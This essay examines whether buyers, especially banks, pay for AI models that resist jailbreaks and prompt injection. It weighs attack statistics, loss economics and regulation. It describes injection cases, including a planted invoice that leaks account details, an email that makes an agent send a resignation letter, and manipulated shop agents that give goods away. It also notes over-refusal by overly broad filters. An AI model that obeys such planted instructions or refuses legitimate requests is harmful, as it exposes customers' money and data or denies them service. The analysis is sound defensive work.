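# Resistance to manipulation, buyer demand and market incentives for AI safety

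## What resistance to manipulation is, and why it might make safety profitable

AI researchers use "robustness" to mean how reliably a model keeps to its intended behaviour when someone is trying to manipulate it. Manipulation means deliberately using what the model reads or sees to make it act against the wishes of the company that built it or the company that uses it. Ordinary sentences can be enough to do this without a stolen password or a break-in, whether someone types them into a chat window or leaves them on a web page for the model to read.

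Businesses now buy access to models and let them handle customers, records and money. A model that strangers can talk into giving away records or money is a bad purchase. If buyers recognise this and pay more for models that resist manipulation, the companies that train models can profit from making them safer, and the market would produce some part of AI safety without a law requiring it.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and ordinary error

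A bank might put an AI assistant in its app to answer questions about accounts, read documents that customers upload, and refund fees. An assistant that takes actions, such as moving money, as well as answering questions is called an *agent*.

Suppose a customer spends an hour talking the bank's assistant into refunding a fee that the bank's rules do not let it refund. This is a *jailbreak*, in which the user manipulates the model into doing something it should refuse. Now suppose an honest customer uploads a trader's invoice and asks for help disputing the charge. The trader has hidden an instruction to the assistant in the invoice, and the assistant follows it and sends the trader the customer's account details. This is *prompt injection*. The manipulator is someone outside the conversation, and the customer may never find out. Finally, suppose a customer asks for the overdraft rate and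 the assistant gives last year's. This is ordinary error, which happens without anyone trying to mislead the assistant.

Usage in the field is looser than this. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* attributes the attack to a third party who is neither the user nor the AI. But the company also publishes figures for "direct" prompt injections, which arrive through the chat and so are closer to the case of the customer who wants a refund than to that of the trader with the invoice.

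Prompt injection works because language models don't separate instructions from data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text that someone enters on a website runs as a database command. Programmers learned to stop that attack by keeping commands and data apart, so that data can never run as a command. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, and it processes the bank's instructions and the trader's invoice alike as part of that text.

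The attacks have also grown subtler. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the effective ones to social engineering, in which fraudsters trick office staff. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack that read like a routine email about a restructuring and worked half the time in testing. Filters that scan incoming text usually miss such messages, because detecting them means detecting a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

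OpenAI advises treating the agent like a refund clerk whom someone will eventually fool, and capping the refunds the clerk can give. *Surrounding safeguards* are protections outside the model, such as narrow permissions, spending limits and human approval, that limit the damage when manipulation works. They also compete with robustness for the bank's money, since a bank with a low enough cap on refunds may not care much how easily its assistant can be manipulated.

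### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

Suppose the assistant answers 99.9% of customers' questions correctly. That figure is an average over the questions people happen to ask, so the bank can infer little from it about how the assistant will handle questions chosen to make it fail. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes how researchers trained an adversary against KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. The adversary won 97% of the time, using less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. KataGo was strong against ordinary opponents but still had weaknesses that a dedicated opponent could find.

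Results also depend on who is attacking. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained solely to attack its other models. In one set of test scenarios, human testers got past GPT-5.1 in 13% of cases, while GPT-Red did so in 84%.

And an attacker can try again. Write p for the chance that one attempt succeeds, and assume for the moment that the attempts are independent of one another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

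1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 100, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Cutting p to 0.1% lowers that chance to about 10%, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts raises it back to 63%. For a bank, k is the total number of attempts by everyone who tries, so it can be very large at a bank with many customers.

Real attempts are not independent. Some of the assistant's tasks may be easy to corrupt and others nearly impossible, and the formula then overstates the danger. If attacks succeeded 2% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half, the average p would still be 1%, but the probability that at least one of 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task would succeed would be only about 43%. Figures that Anthropic released in February 2026 fit this pattern. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards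 and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, where the formula would give practically 100%. The formula can also understate the danger, because an attacker who studies each failure raises p as the attempts go on, and once one wording works, other people can copy it. An *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that succeed in a test, therefore means little unless one knows how many tries the attackers had and how good they were.

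An easy way to lower the rate of successful attacks is to make the model refuse more. An assistant that refused every refund request could not be tricked into granting one, but it would be useless to the bank. Any gain in security must therefore be weighed against *over-refusal*, the refusal of legitimate requests because safeguards are too broad. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025) gives the example of filters that Anthropic built to screen its model's inputs and outputs. They cut the success rate of jailbreaks in automated tests from 86% to 4.4%, but an early version blocked many harmless requests and needed about 20% more computing. Later versions reduced both problems. In a public trial, four participants still got past all eight levels of the defence after five days. OpenAI tested for over-refusal when it used GPT-Red to harden its models, and found that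 they had become more robust without refusing more legitimate requests.

### How far robustness has come

In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025), a post about an agent that operates a web browser for its user, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In the company's demonstration, a user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a planted email in the inbox and sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead. Two weeks earlier, David C had written that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated, and that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be the wrong place for a language model.

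Models have improved a good deal since. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, trained against GPT-Red's attacks, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest direct-injection test, it failed a sixth as often as the best model the company was selling four months earlier. But TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) points out that attacks through tools and outside content, like the trader's invoice, succeeded more often. GPT-Red also made the AI agent running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

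The programmer and writer Simon Willison, who follows these attacks closely, agreed in June 2026 that the laboratories' training had made them much harder to carry out. But Willison (2026) advised against any system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage, even after some 6,000 attempts on an email-reading agent had failed. His caution is reasonable, because even if those attempts had been independent, 6,000 failures in a row would be compatible with a success rate of about one in 2,000, and a better attacker might succeed more often.

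Governments' cyber agencies have been more cautious than the laboratories. In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It lists prompt injection and jailbreaks among the dangers and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that advice would rule out the bank's assistant. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reported that by October three American agencies were listing ten voluntary practices for handling agents that had already gone wrong. Attacks are also now occurring outside the laboratory. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found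 websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

A developer can therefore sell a bank a lower chance of failure, but not immunity to manipulation. A market could in principle put a price on that lower chance, as it does with the reliability of cars.

### The argument in seven premises

The *developer* trains the model and sells access to it. The *deployer*, here the bank, buys that access and uses the model in its business. The *user* is the bank's customer. *Third parties* are people who have no contract with either company but whom the model may still harm or help. One example is a pensioner who banks elsewhere and loses her savings to a fraud that the assistant contributed to.

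Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models the commercial part of this chain with two profit calculations. The developer's profit is the access fees it collects, less the cost of running the model and less its *safety investment*, the money and effort it spends making the model less likely to cause harm. The deployer's profit is its sales, less its production costs, the access fee, its own safety investment and the cost of accidents. In the basic model, only the deployer bears the cost of accidents. A developer that makes its model safer therefore saves the bank money, but profits only if some of that saving reaches it through the fees.

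For the market to deliver safety in this way, seven things have to be true:

1. Manipulable models cost deployers money. When somebody manipulates the assistant, the bank loses the refund, compensates the victim or loses customers.
2. Buyers act on that cost. The bank gives it weight when choosing a model, and does not simply take the cleverest or the cheapest one and rely on surrounding safeguards for the rest.
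3. Buyers can tell robust models from fragile ones. Otherwise there is an *information asymmetry*: the seller knows the quality of the product and the buyer does not, so the buyer has little reason to pay extra for it.
4. Deployers' savings reach the developer. Robustness has to bring in enough in higher prices or extra sales to cover what it costs to produce.
5. Competition between developers does not wear the incentive away. A rival that skimps on safety and brings out a cheaper or more capable model sooner must not walk off with the bank's business.
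6. The losses fall on the parties to the sale. The pensioner's savings are an *externality*, a cost to someone outside the transaction, and neither the bank nor the developer will count them in the price unless something makes them.
7. The safety that buyers pay for is the safety that society needs. A bank wants an assistant that does not give away refunds. It has much less reason to care whether the same model would help a stranger to make a weapon.

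Each of these conditions can be partly met, and the consequences depend on which one fails. If banks cannot check developers' claims about robustness, developers have only a weak incentive to improve it. If the losses fall on outsiders, or banks want protection only against petty fraud, developers may have a strong incentive to improve robustness but still not address the worst dangers.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has a commercial interest in arguing that safety is profitable. He told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, that the company had found "synergies" between its safety research and what large companies want to buy: "Businesses value trust and reliability." A Salesforce executive gave this some support, saying that customers in finance and health care had pushed Salesforce towards Anthropic because they thought its model more secure. Yet Kahn judged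 that Anthropic wins business largely because its models do better at the work companies need, especially coding. In his years at OpenAI, according to Time's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei himself came to worry that market incentives could undermine safety. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, doubts the sales pitch because talk of danger reassures corporate buyers but may frighten the public, which is why airlines long ago dropped the word "safe" from their advertising. Among economic theorists, Tsoy finds that profit can motivate safety work all along the chain, but that the developer may do too little of it because it does not collect the full value. The economic model covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophes. AI Frontiers adds that developers have less reason to pay for protections on models that anyone may download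 and alter, because others can remove them cheaply. Researchers once stripped the safeguards from one of Meta's models for $200.

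## What a manipulable model costs the firm that deploys it

The argument for profitable safety begins with the claim that manipulation costs deployers money. For the bank with the refund assistant, that cost has four parts:

- *Direct loss* is the money or property that leaves the bank when manipulation works, plus whatever the bank pays to customers who suffered by it.
- *Response and repair* covers the staff who work out what happened, the lawyers, the letters to customers, and the days on which the bank has to switch the assistant off.
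- *Surrounding safeguards and staff review* cost money every year, even if nobody attacks. Programmers have to build the limits, and clerks have to approve whatever the assistant may not do alone.
- *The value of uses never attempted* is what the bank would have saved or earned by giving the assistant work that it holds back because it does not trust the model.

Newspapers report the direct losses and repair costs that follow an incident. Spending on safeguards is harder to see because it is part of the ordinary budget, and the value lost when the firm avoids a use altogether does not appear in its accounts. Counting incidents therefore understates the cost of a manipulable model, perhaps by a lot.

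### Expected loss and the price of a better model

For the losses that follow an attack, security managers use a simple product:

expected annual loss = attempts per year × success rate × average loss per success

Suppose that people make 20,000 attempts a year to get an undeserved refund out of the bank's assistant, and that 2% of them succeed. The assistant may refund up to $100 without approval. Manipulators always take the full $100, and each case uses up another $50 of staff time. (These figures are invented.) The bank should then expect to lose

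20,000 × 0.02 × $150 = $60,000 a year

A model that is successfully manipulated half as often would bring this down to $30,000. If the two models were alike in every other way, the bank should be willing to pay up to $30,000 a year more for the better one. If it now pays $100,000 a year for access, that is a premium of 30%.

The average loss is the hardest of the three numbers to estimate, because a few very bad cases can dominate it. Suppose that one success in 400 also leads to a leak of customer records, which costs the bank $1 million. With 400 successes a year, the bank should expect one leak a year. Its expected loss would be $1.06 million a year, and halving the success rate would be worth $530,000. But the bank would have about a 60% chance of getting through its first six months without a leak. In that case, the average loss in its records would be $150, when the true figure is $2,650.

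The number of attempts also changes with the success rate. If an assistant rarely gives in, some people will stop trying, in which case halving the success rate cuts the loss by more than half. Others will try twice as often, which cancels the gain.

### How much protection is worth buying

In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published a model of how much a firm should spend on information security. A breach would cost the firm L, and without further spending it happens with probability v, so the expected loss is vL. If the firm spends z, the probability falls to S(z, v). The net benefit of the spending is

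[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

Gordon and Loeb assumed that every extra dollar lowers the probability of a breach, but by less than the dollar before. The firm should stop at the point where one more dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by exactly a dollar. They worked this out for two classes of function:

S = v / (αz + 1)^β  and  S = v^(αz + 1)

Here α (above zero) and β (at least 1) measure how much protection the money buys. For both classes, the best amount to spend is at most 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss.

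For the class on the right, the function equals v × e^(−kz), where k = −α ln v. Spending is optimal when the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. This happens when kvL × e^(−kz) = 1, which gives z = ln(kvL)/k. As a share of the expected loss vL, that spending is ln(x)/x, where x = kvL. The share is at most 1/e, or about 37%, which it reaches at x = e. For the class on the left, the maximum share is 25% when β is 1 and approaches 37% as β grows.

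The ceiling is low because protection becomes expensive long before the danger is gone, so a sensible firm accepts some risk. With the function on the right, k is close to zero when a breach is almost certain, so each dollar reduces the risk very little and the best amount to spend may, oddly, be nothing. A firm with an agent like that would probably do better not to deploy it, though the model does not include that choice.

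The bank's ceiling would be about $22,000, which is 37% of $60,000, even though halving the success rate was worth $30,000 to it. Both figures can be right because the ceiling applies to spending that the bank can adjust a dollar at a time, with the success rate falling smoothly as spending rises, whereas choosing between two models is a single step.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether their ceiling held for every function that met their general assumptions, and Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that it does not. He constructed a case in which the firm should spend 50% of the expected loss, and with slightly looser assumptions, the figure came close to 100%. If, for example, a fixed sum buys a repair that removes the danger completely, and anything less buys nothing, the firm should pay any price below the full expected loss. The 37% ceiling holds when each extra dollar removes no larger a share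 of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. That makes it a fair guide to a budget for monitoring and testing, but not to the most a bank should pay for a better model.

### What manipulation has cost so far

Most of the well-known cases involve very small direct losses. In December 2023 a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, talked its chatbot into agreeing to sell a new Tahoe, a large and expensive car, for one dollar. The chatbot even called the offer legally binding. The dealer did not hand over the car, but it took the chatbot down after the exchange spread online. Its costs were therefore repair, embarrassment and the loss of a sales tool. (Two months later a Canadian tribunal did hold Air Canada to what its chatbot had told a customer, but that was an ordinary error.)

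Unlike the dealer's chatbot, which could only talk, the version of Claude in Project Vend ran a small shop, where it ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers. Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs began the project in March 2025 in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Employees talked the model into discounts and got some goods for free. In about a month the shop's worth fell from around $1,000 to under $800. Manipulation explains only part of the fall, because the model also bought metal cubes and sold them at a loss without being tricked.

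Later in 2025 a similar machine went into the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal, where reporters tried to break it. Joanna Stern, the paper's technology columnist, wrote that it gave away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and finished more than $1,000 in the red. The loss was more than the money the machine had started with, but it was trivial for a newspaper because the machine controlled very little.

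Anthropic's own shop did better in a second phase, with newer models, and no longer lost money in most weeks. The company attributed much of the improvement to making the agent check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Anthropic also installed a second AI agent as the shop's manager, which worked less well. The manager approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. An AI supervisor may be open to the same kind of persuasion as the agent it supervises.

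A buyer can't learn from these cases how much the choice of model matters, because none of them compares models under the same attack. Microsoft researchers made that comparison in Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market they released in November 2025. Agents shopping on customers' behalf dealt with agents selling on businesses' behalf, and some of the sellers tried to manipulate the shoppers. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted everything the researchers tried. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave way only to the strongest prompt injections. GPT-4o and two smaller models that anyone can download sent all their payments to the manipulators under prompt injection. The market was artificial, and developers have since replaced these models with better ones, but a firm could have chosen any of them that year, and in this test the manipulation's success rate ranged from zero to 100% depending on the model.

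By far the largest loss in which a firm's own AI played some part is the theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) describes the attack, drawing on Binance's own investigation. In June an engineer on the exchange's wallet team downloaded a developer tool the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but by then the hackers knew who worked on the team. In September another engineer, who was looking for a new job, downloaded malicious code during a fake interview. On 20 October the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they emptied five wallets of one cryptocurrency in four minutes and moved on to others. The last unauthorised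 transfer came nearly four hours after the first.

The hack's cost to Binance goes well beyond the stolen coins. In its *Security Incident Update*, published within hours of the hack, the exchange suspended deposits and withdrawals and promised to cover all losses from its emergency fund and its own money. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about $2.85 billion of the assets had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November, which leaves about $3.45 billion outstanding. Binance has since said it will spend more on AI-based detection and is working on a fund for security research.

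Sources disagree about how much manipulable AI contributed to the Binance hack. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post, in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, that the internal AI tool was the only new element in the attack. The other steps, including a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, did not require a model. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, puts more of the blame on AI, because the engineer in June had been trying to install an AI coding tool. But the program that infected the computer was a tampered copy of Homebrew, an ordinary tool for installing software. Ingham (2026) reports in *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day* that Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, told the Oxford Union that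 AI is helping attackers hack the industry several times a day. That may well be true, but it concerns the attackers' own tools, not the robustness of the victim's.

Segal's reading best fits the sequence of events, and even the step on 20 October is doubtful evidence for the value of robust models. The hackers were working from an employee's computer. If the AI tool did for them only what it would have done for that employee, a model much harder to trick might have done the same, and narrower permissions would have been better protection. Segal advises running unfamiliar code on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. This costs almost nothing and would have stopped the September infection.

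### The argument that most firms do not need robust models

These cases give a sceptic good reason to doubt that manipulable models cost firms much. The losses that clearly came from manipulating a model were small, and the model may have mattered little in the one enormous theft. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, go further and advise most companies against building robust models for now. Their argument, first circulated in 2023 and published in 2025, is about systems that classify things, such as spam filters, fraud detectors and face recognition.

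Their starting point is that robustness has a price. They estimate that training a robust model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing, and the result usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Let A be the accuracy of the normal model, z the accuracy that a robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that come from attackers. An ordinary mistake costs c_n and a successful attack costs c_a. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the normal model works, so its expected cost per input is

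c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a p

In their equation the robust model makes mistakes at the same rate whether or not the input comes from an attacker, so its cost is

c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a p(1 − A + z)

If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the two models break even when the robust model's accuracy equals the normal model's accuracy times the share of inputs that aren't attacks (z = Ap). If the normal model is 95% accurate and attackers are behind 1% of inputs, the robust model is worth having only if it is at least 94.05% accurate, which is less than one percentage point below the normal model. That is before counting the cost of the extra training.

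They also think that p is close to zero for most businesses. An attacker might corrupt the data on which a model trains, but seldom has the access or a good enough reason. An attacker might also try to extract the model or its data, but firms already have techniques against that. Attacks that require full knowledge of the model are impractical because anyone with that much access has easier ways to do harm. Someone who wants to change a patient's diagnosis, for example, can alter the medical record instead of the scan. Attackers who know less about the model succeed less often. In one set of experiments on image recognition, attacks that always worked with full knowledge worked at most a third of the time without it.

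Where attacks are likely, Raff and colleagues usually find a cheaper defense than a robust model. A firm can make users register with a credit card, add handwritten rules, retrain the model every quarter so that old attacks stop working, or have staff check a random sample of its decisions. They support this with eight published cases. In the costliest, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to fool the face recognition that a Chinese government tax office used to approve invoices, and took $77 million. They propose using fingerprints to prevent this, or registering people in person and issuing them cryptographic keys. But they call a robust model one of the few workable answers for an antivirus program, because anyone could obtain a copy and study it.

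For the classifiers they had in mind, this is persuasive. An agent that reads material from strangers is in a different position.

First, the attacks are more likely. Jailbreaks and prompt injections are closest to what Raff and colleagues call evasion, which means giving a finished model an input that misleads it. Evasion by an attacker with little or no inside knowledge is the only kind of attack they grade as realistic, and they say a robust model would be an important defence against it. Their eight cases do not include an agent, and they left out incidents in which people fooled a system without using machine learning, such as when Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages. For an agent, these incidents matter most, because a trader can hide an instruction in an invoice without it, and an instruction on a web page can reach every agent that visits the page.

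The assumption of equal costs matters even more. Raff and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic, since a customer who gets a loan by mistake may pay it back, while a fraudster will have moved the money abroad. If a successful attack costs r times as much as an ordinary mistake, their equation gives a break-even point of

z = rpA / (1 − p + rp)

If baseline accuracy is still 95% and 1% of inputs are still hostile, a robust model can give up 8.7 percentage points of accuracy and break even when an attack costs ten times as much as a mistake. When an attack costs a hundred times as much, the model can give up nearly 48 points, which would make it wrong on more than half of all inputs. The advice against robustness therefore depends heavily on this cost ratio, which each deployer has to estimate for itself. An assistant's wrong answer about an overdraft rate might lead to one phone call to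 the bank, whereas a manipulator will aim for the most expensive thing the assistant can do.

The cost of robustness is also different for a bank that buys access to a language model, because the developer pays for the training once and spreads the cost over all its customers. The loss of accuracy may also be smaller than it was for classifiers, since OpenAI found no rise in over-refusal after its training against GPT-Red. Refusals are only one kind of error, but if z is close to zero, the robust model is the better buy under this equation at any positive rate of attack, unless it costs more.

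Raff and colleagues also make exceptions, recommending robust models for governments, for companies whose models end up inside other firms' products, and for banks and other financial institutions, which are attacked constantly because the rewards are so high. They expect the exceptions to grow, because once firms have closed the easier routes of attack, the model will be the easiest one left. Given these exceptions, their objection implies only that the market for robust models is limited. A retailer that uses a model to summarise its own sales reports has little reason to pay for robustness, and there may be many more such buyers than banks.

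### When safeguards can replace a robust model

Their point about cheaper safeguards is stronger than their point about likelihood, even for agents. Robustness lowers the success rate, while most surrounding safeguards lower the average loss per success. Expected loss is the product of these numbers, so the more a bank lowers one, the less it gains by lowering the other. Suppose the bank cuts the assistant's refund limit from $100 to $25. A successful manipulation now costs $75, counting staff time, and the expected loss falls from $60,000 to $30,000. The more robust model, which halves the success rate, would then save the bank only another $15,000.

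Limits on an assistant work best when they rarely interfere with honest work. The Korean lawyer Lee Kwang-wook, in an *AI & Law* column (2026) written after the Binance theft, advises firms to separate permission to look something up from permission to change it, and permission to draft a message from permission to send it. An assistant that summarises documents doesn't need the full customer list or the ability to send files to any address. Removing these permissions has almost no effect on the firm's work, and an attacker who fools the assistant then gains very little. Delays also cause little trouble when the bank can reverse a payment the next morning.

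Other agents are valuable because of how much they can access. An agent that handles an executive's email has to read messages from strangers, see confidential correspondence and send replies. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", because a stranger's message can trick the agent into sending out confidential material. Removing any one of the three abilities makes the agent much safer but leaves it unable to handle the email. The firm could instead have a clerk approve every action, but if the clerk studies each one closely enough to catch a deception, the firm is paying for the clerk as well as the agent, and if the clerk only glances at them, the check gives little protection. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards can add friction for users and work for developers.

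The fourth part of the cost can be larger than the losses. Suppose the bank with the $100 limit also receives 24,000 honest claims a year for refunds of between $100 and $500, which staff handle at $5 each, or $120,000 in total. Raising the assistant's limit to $500 would save all of that, but every successful manipulation would then cost the bank another $400. With a 2% success rate, the extra losses would be $160,000 a year, so the bank keeps the $100 limit and forgoes the savings. With a 1% success rate, they would be $80,000, so the bank would save money overall by raising the limit.

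A bank that bought the more robust model and raised the limit would lose $110,000 a year to manipulators, up from $60,000. It would still be $70,000 a year better off, because it would no longer need staff for those claims. That is more than twice the $30,000 the model seemed to be worth when the bank counted only avoided losses. Banks restrict their agents today, so some may be in this position even if they have had no incidents. A higher limit would probably attract more manipulators, but attempts would have to rise by more than 60% to leave the bank worse off than before.

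## What banks require of AI models and agents

Banks have about as strong a reason as any buyer to want models that resist manipulation. Even Raff and colleagues, who advise most firms against paying for robustness, made an exception for banks. If banks don't act on the cost of a manipulable model, other buyers probably won't either.

Banks deal with AI agents in two roles. As a *buyer*, a bank picks a model for its own staff and customers, tests it and decides what it may do. As a *gatekeeper*, a bank decides whether a customer's outside agent may act in that customer's account. The bank does not pay for that agent and usually has no contract with the company behind it. Most news about banks and agents in late 2026 concerned gatekeeping, so it is a poor guide to what banks want as buyers.

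### Why banks have more to lose

An agent with access to bank accounts can send money out of them itself. Instant payments settle in seconds, and a competent thief moves the money on before anyone notices. The agent can also see balances, salaries and addresses, which help the thief plan the next fraud.

The law often makes the bank pay for such losses. In the United States, Regulation E limits what consumers can lose to electronic transfers they did not authorise. For example, a customer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days generally loses at most $50 (Colliander 2026, *Bankerna*). If a trader's hidden instruction made the bank's own assistant send him a customer's money, the customer would not have authorised the payment, and the bank would probably have to refund it. British banks are liable for even more. Since October 2024, they have had to reimburse most consumers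 whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer themselves, up to £85,000 a case, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the bill.

Banks also answer to supervisors, who can fine them, restrict their business or order repairs before any attack happens. *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in October that American and European supervisors were scrutinising banks' AI agents, their cybersecurity safeguards and their ability to recover from serious disruption. Even a bank that expects few losses may want evidence that its assistant is hard to manipulate, because a supervisor may ask for it.

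### What the rules ask a bank to show

The *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011, was the main American text on models in banking for fifteen years. It defined a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. People independent of the model's builders had to check its logic, monitor it in use and compare its estimates with outcomes. A bank that bought a model was supposed to get the seller's test results. It was never clear whether the definition covered chatbots, which produce text.

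In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 text with new guidance on model risk that excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing fast. Banks have to choose controls for it under their general risk management. The guidance therefore covers an older statistical model that flags suspicious payments, but not the refund assistant.

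The exclusion probably matters less for robustness than it seems to, because model validation is designed to check whether estimates are sound, including in unusual conditions. A validator could have followed the 2011 text exactly and approved an assistant without trying to talk it into an undeserved refund.

Two other American texts are more relevant to the problem. One is the agencies' information security standards, which are binding and based on a 1999 law. They require banks to test the main controls that protect customer records, and to have independent people run or review the tests. An AI assistant that can read those records is part of what the bank has to protect, so an examiner could reasonably ask how the bank knows that a hidden instruction won't make the assistant reveal them. But the bank decides how and how often to test, based on its own risk assessment.

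The other text, the agencies' 2023 guidance on third-party relationships, starts from the principle that a bank remains responsible for work it hands to a supplier. Before signing, the bank should examine the supplier's security, which can include the results of penetration tests, in which hired attackers try to break in. The contract should cover audits and prompt notice of security breaches. If a supplier will not provide enough information, the bank should record the gap and then find another way to control the risk or look for another supplier. This is the closest American supervision comes to making robustness a condition of purchase, since a developer that shares the results of its attack tests is easier to approve than one that doesn't. However, the guidance is not binding, and it notes that a bank may lack the bargaining power to get the terms it wants, which must often be true of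 a small bank dealing with a large AI developer.

European requirements are firmer. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has applied since January 2025 to banks and most other financial firms, and it covers their computer systems whether or not the systems use AI. For a bank, four of its duties bear on manipulation:

- Every year, the bank must test all the systems that support its critical or important functions.
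- The largest and most interconnected institutions must also undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. Testers imitate real attackers and work against the live systems.
- Contracts for critical or important functions must give the bank rights of inspection and audit, and the supplier must take part in the threat-led tests where they concern its service.
- The bank must report major incidents to its supervisor and have a plan for leaving the supplier.

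These duties do not mention prompt injection, but a tester who imitates real attackers would have good reason to try it on an agent that makes payments. Testers might try it on the refund assistant only if the bank classifies small refunds as an important function, which it may well not do. Developers also release new models every few months, so results from a three-year testing cycle could describe a model that the bank stopped using long ago.

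DORA also lets European authorities directly oversee suppliers on which the financial system depends. Their first list of these suppliers, from November 2025, has 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. When a bank rents OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through one of those cloud businesses, this oversight covers the cloud business but not the model's developer. The AI Act is the EU law that explicitly covers inputs designed to make a model err, but that provision applies only to "high-risk" systems, which in a bank are mainly those that score people's credit.

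Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has had its own model risk principles in force since May 2024. They allow for models with qualitative output, which makes them easier to apply to language models, and they hold bought-in models to the same standard as a bank's own. But they apply only to banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements with internal models, and they set no test for manipulation. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which looks after consumers, relies on general duties, such as avoiding foreseeable harm to retail customers. After the National Cyber Security Centre's warning about prompt injection, a British bank would struggle to argue that harm from such an attack was unforeseeable. According to KPMG's *bringing customers with you*, AI that deals with customers has been at the top of the regulatory agenda since July, when the Mills Review, the FCA's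 long-term study of AI in retail finance, came out.

In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. The guidelines explicitly cover generative AI and agents. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI uses, rate how much harm each could do, and match testing, human oversight and security to the rating. A bank in Singapore would have to justify its controls on the refund assistant specifically, while an American bank can treat the assistant like any other software.

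These texts require banks to follow and document a process, but none sets a maximum attack success rate. Supervisors judge the system as a whole, so a bank can comply just as well with a model that is easy to manipulate and a $25 refund limit as with a robust model and a higher limit. The texts still give developers a reason to produce evidence about attacks, and they make it harder for a bank to buy from a developer that has none. The resulting demand is partly for robustness and partly for documents, which large developers can produce more cheaply than small ones.

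### What banks buy for themselves

Much of what banks have bought so far is quite modest, answering questions rather than moving money. In July 2026, Wells Fargo (2026) launched AI Teammate, which helps the bank's financial advisers and their support staff find information and do everyday work. Its users are employees, whom the bank can discipline, so jailbreaks are a small worry. A hidden instruction in a client's document could still mislead the tool, but clients deal with an adviser rather than with the tool itself. Customers have put questions to Wells Fargo's AI tools more than a billion times, according to Wired figures cited by Colliander.

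Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise taking banks' statements about AI adoption "with a pinch of salt", because there is no clear definition and no way to gauge the return. KPMG finds that most of the retail banking executives it speaks to are still trying to work out how to get the best return from agents. KPMG sells advice on the subject, so it has an interest in finding executives who need help, but the two accounts agree.

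This weakens the argument that safety is profitable. The refund assistant's more robust model was valuable to the bank mainly because it allowed a higher limit, and the bank could see that value only because it knew what each manual refund cost. A bank that can't measure what an agent saves can't work out how much more it could save with a more robust one, so it will probably keep the limits tight and choose a model for other reasons. If many "agents" in banks only search and summarise, a successful manipulation does little damage, so robustness is worth little to those banks.

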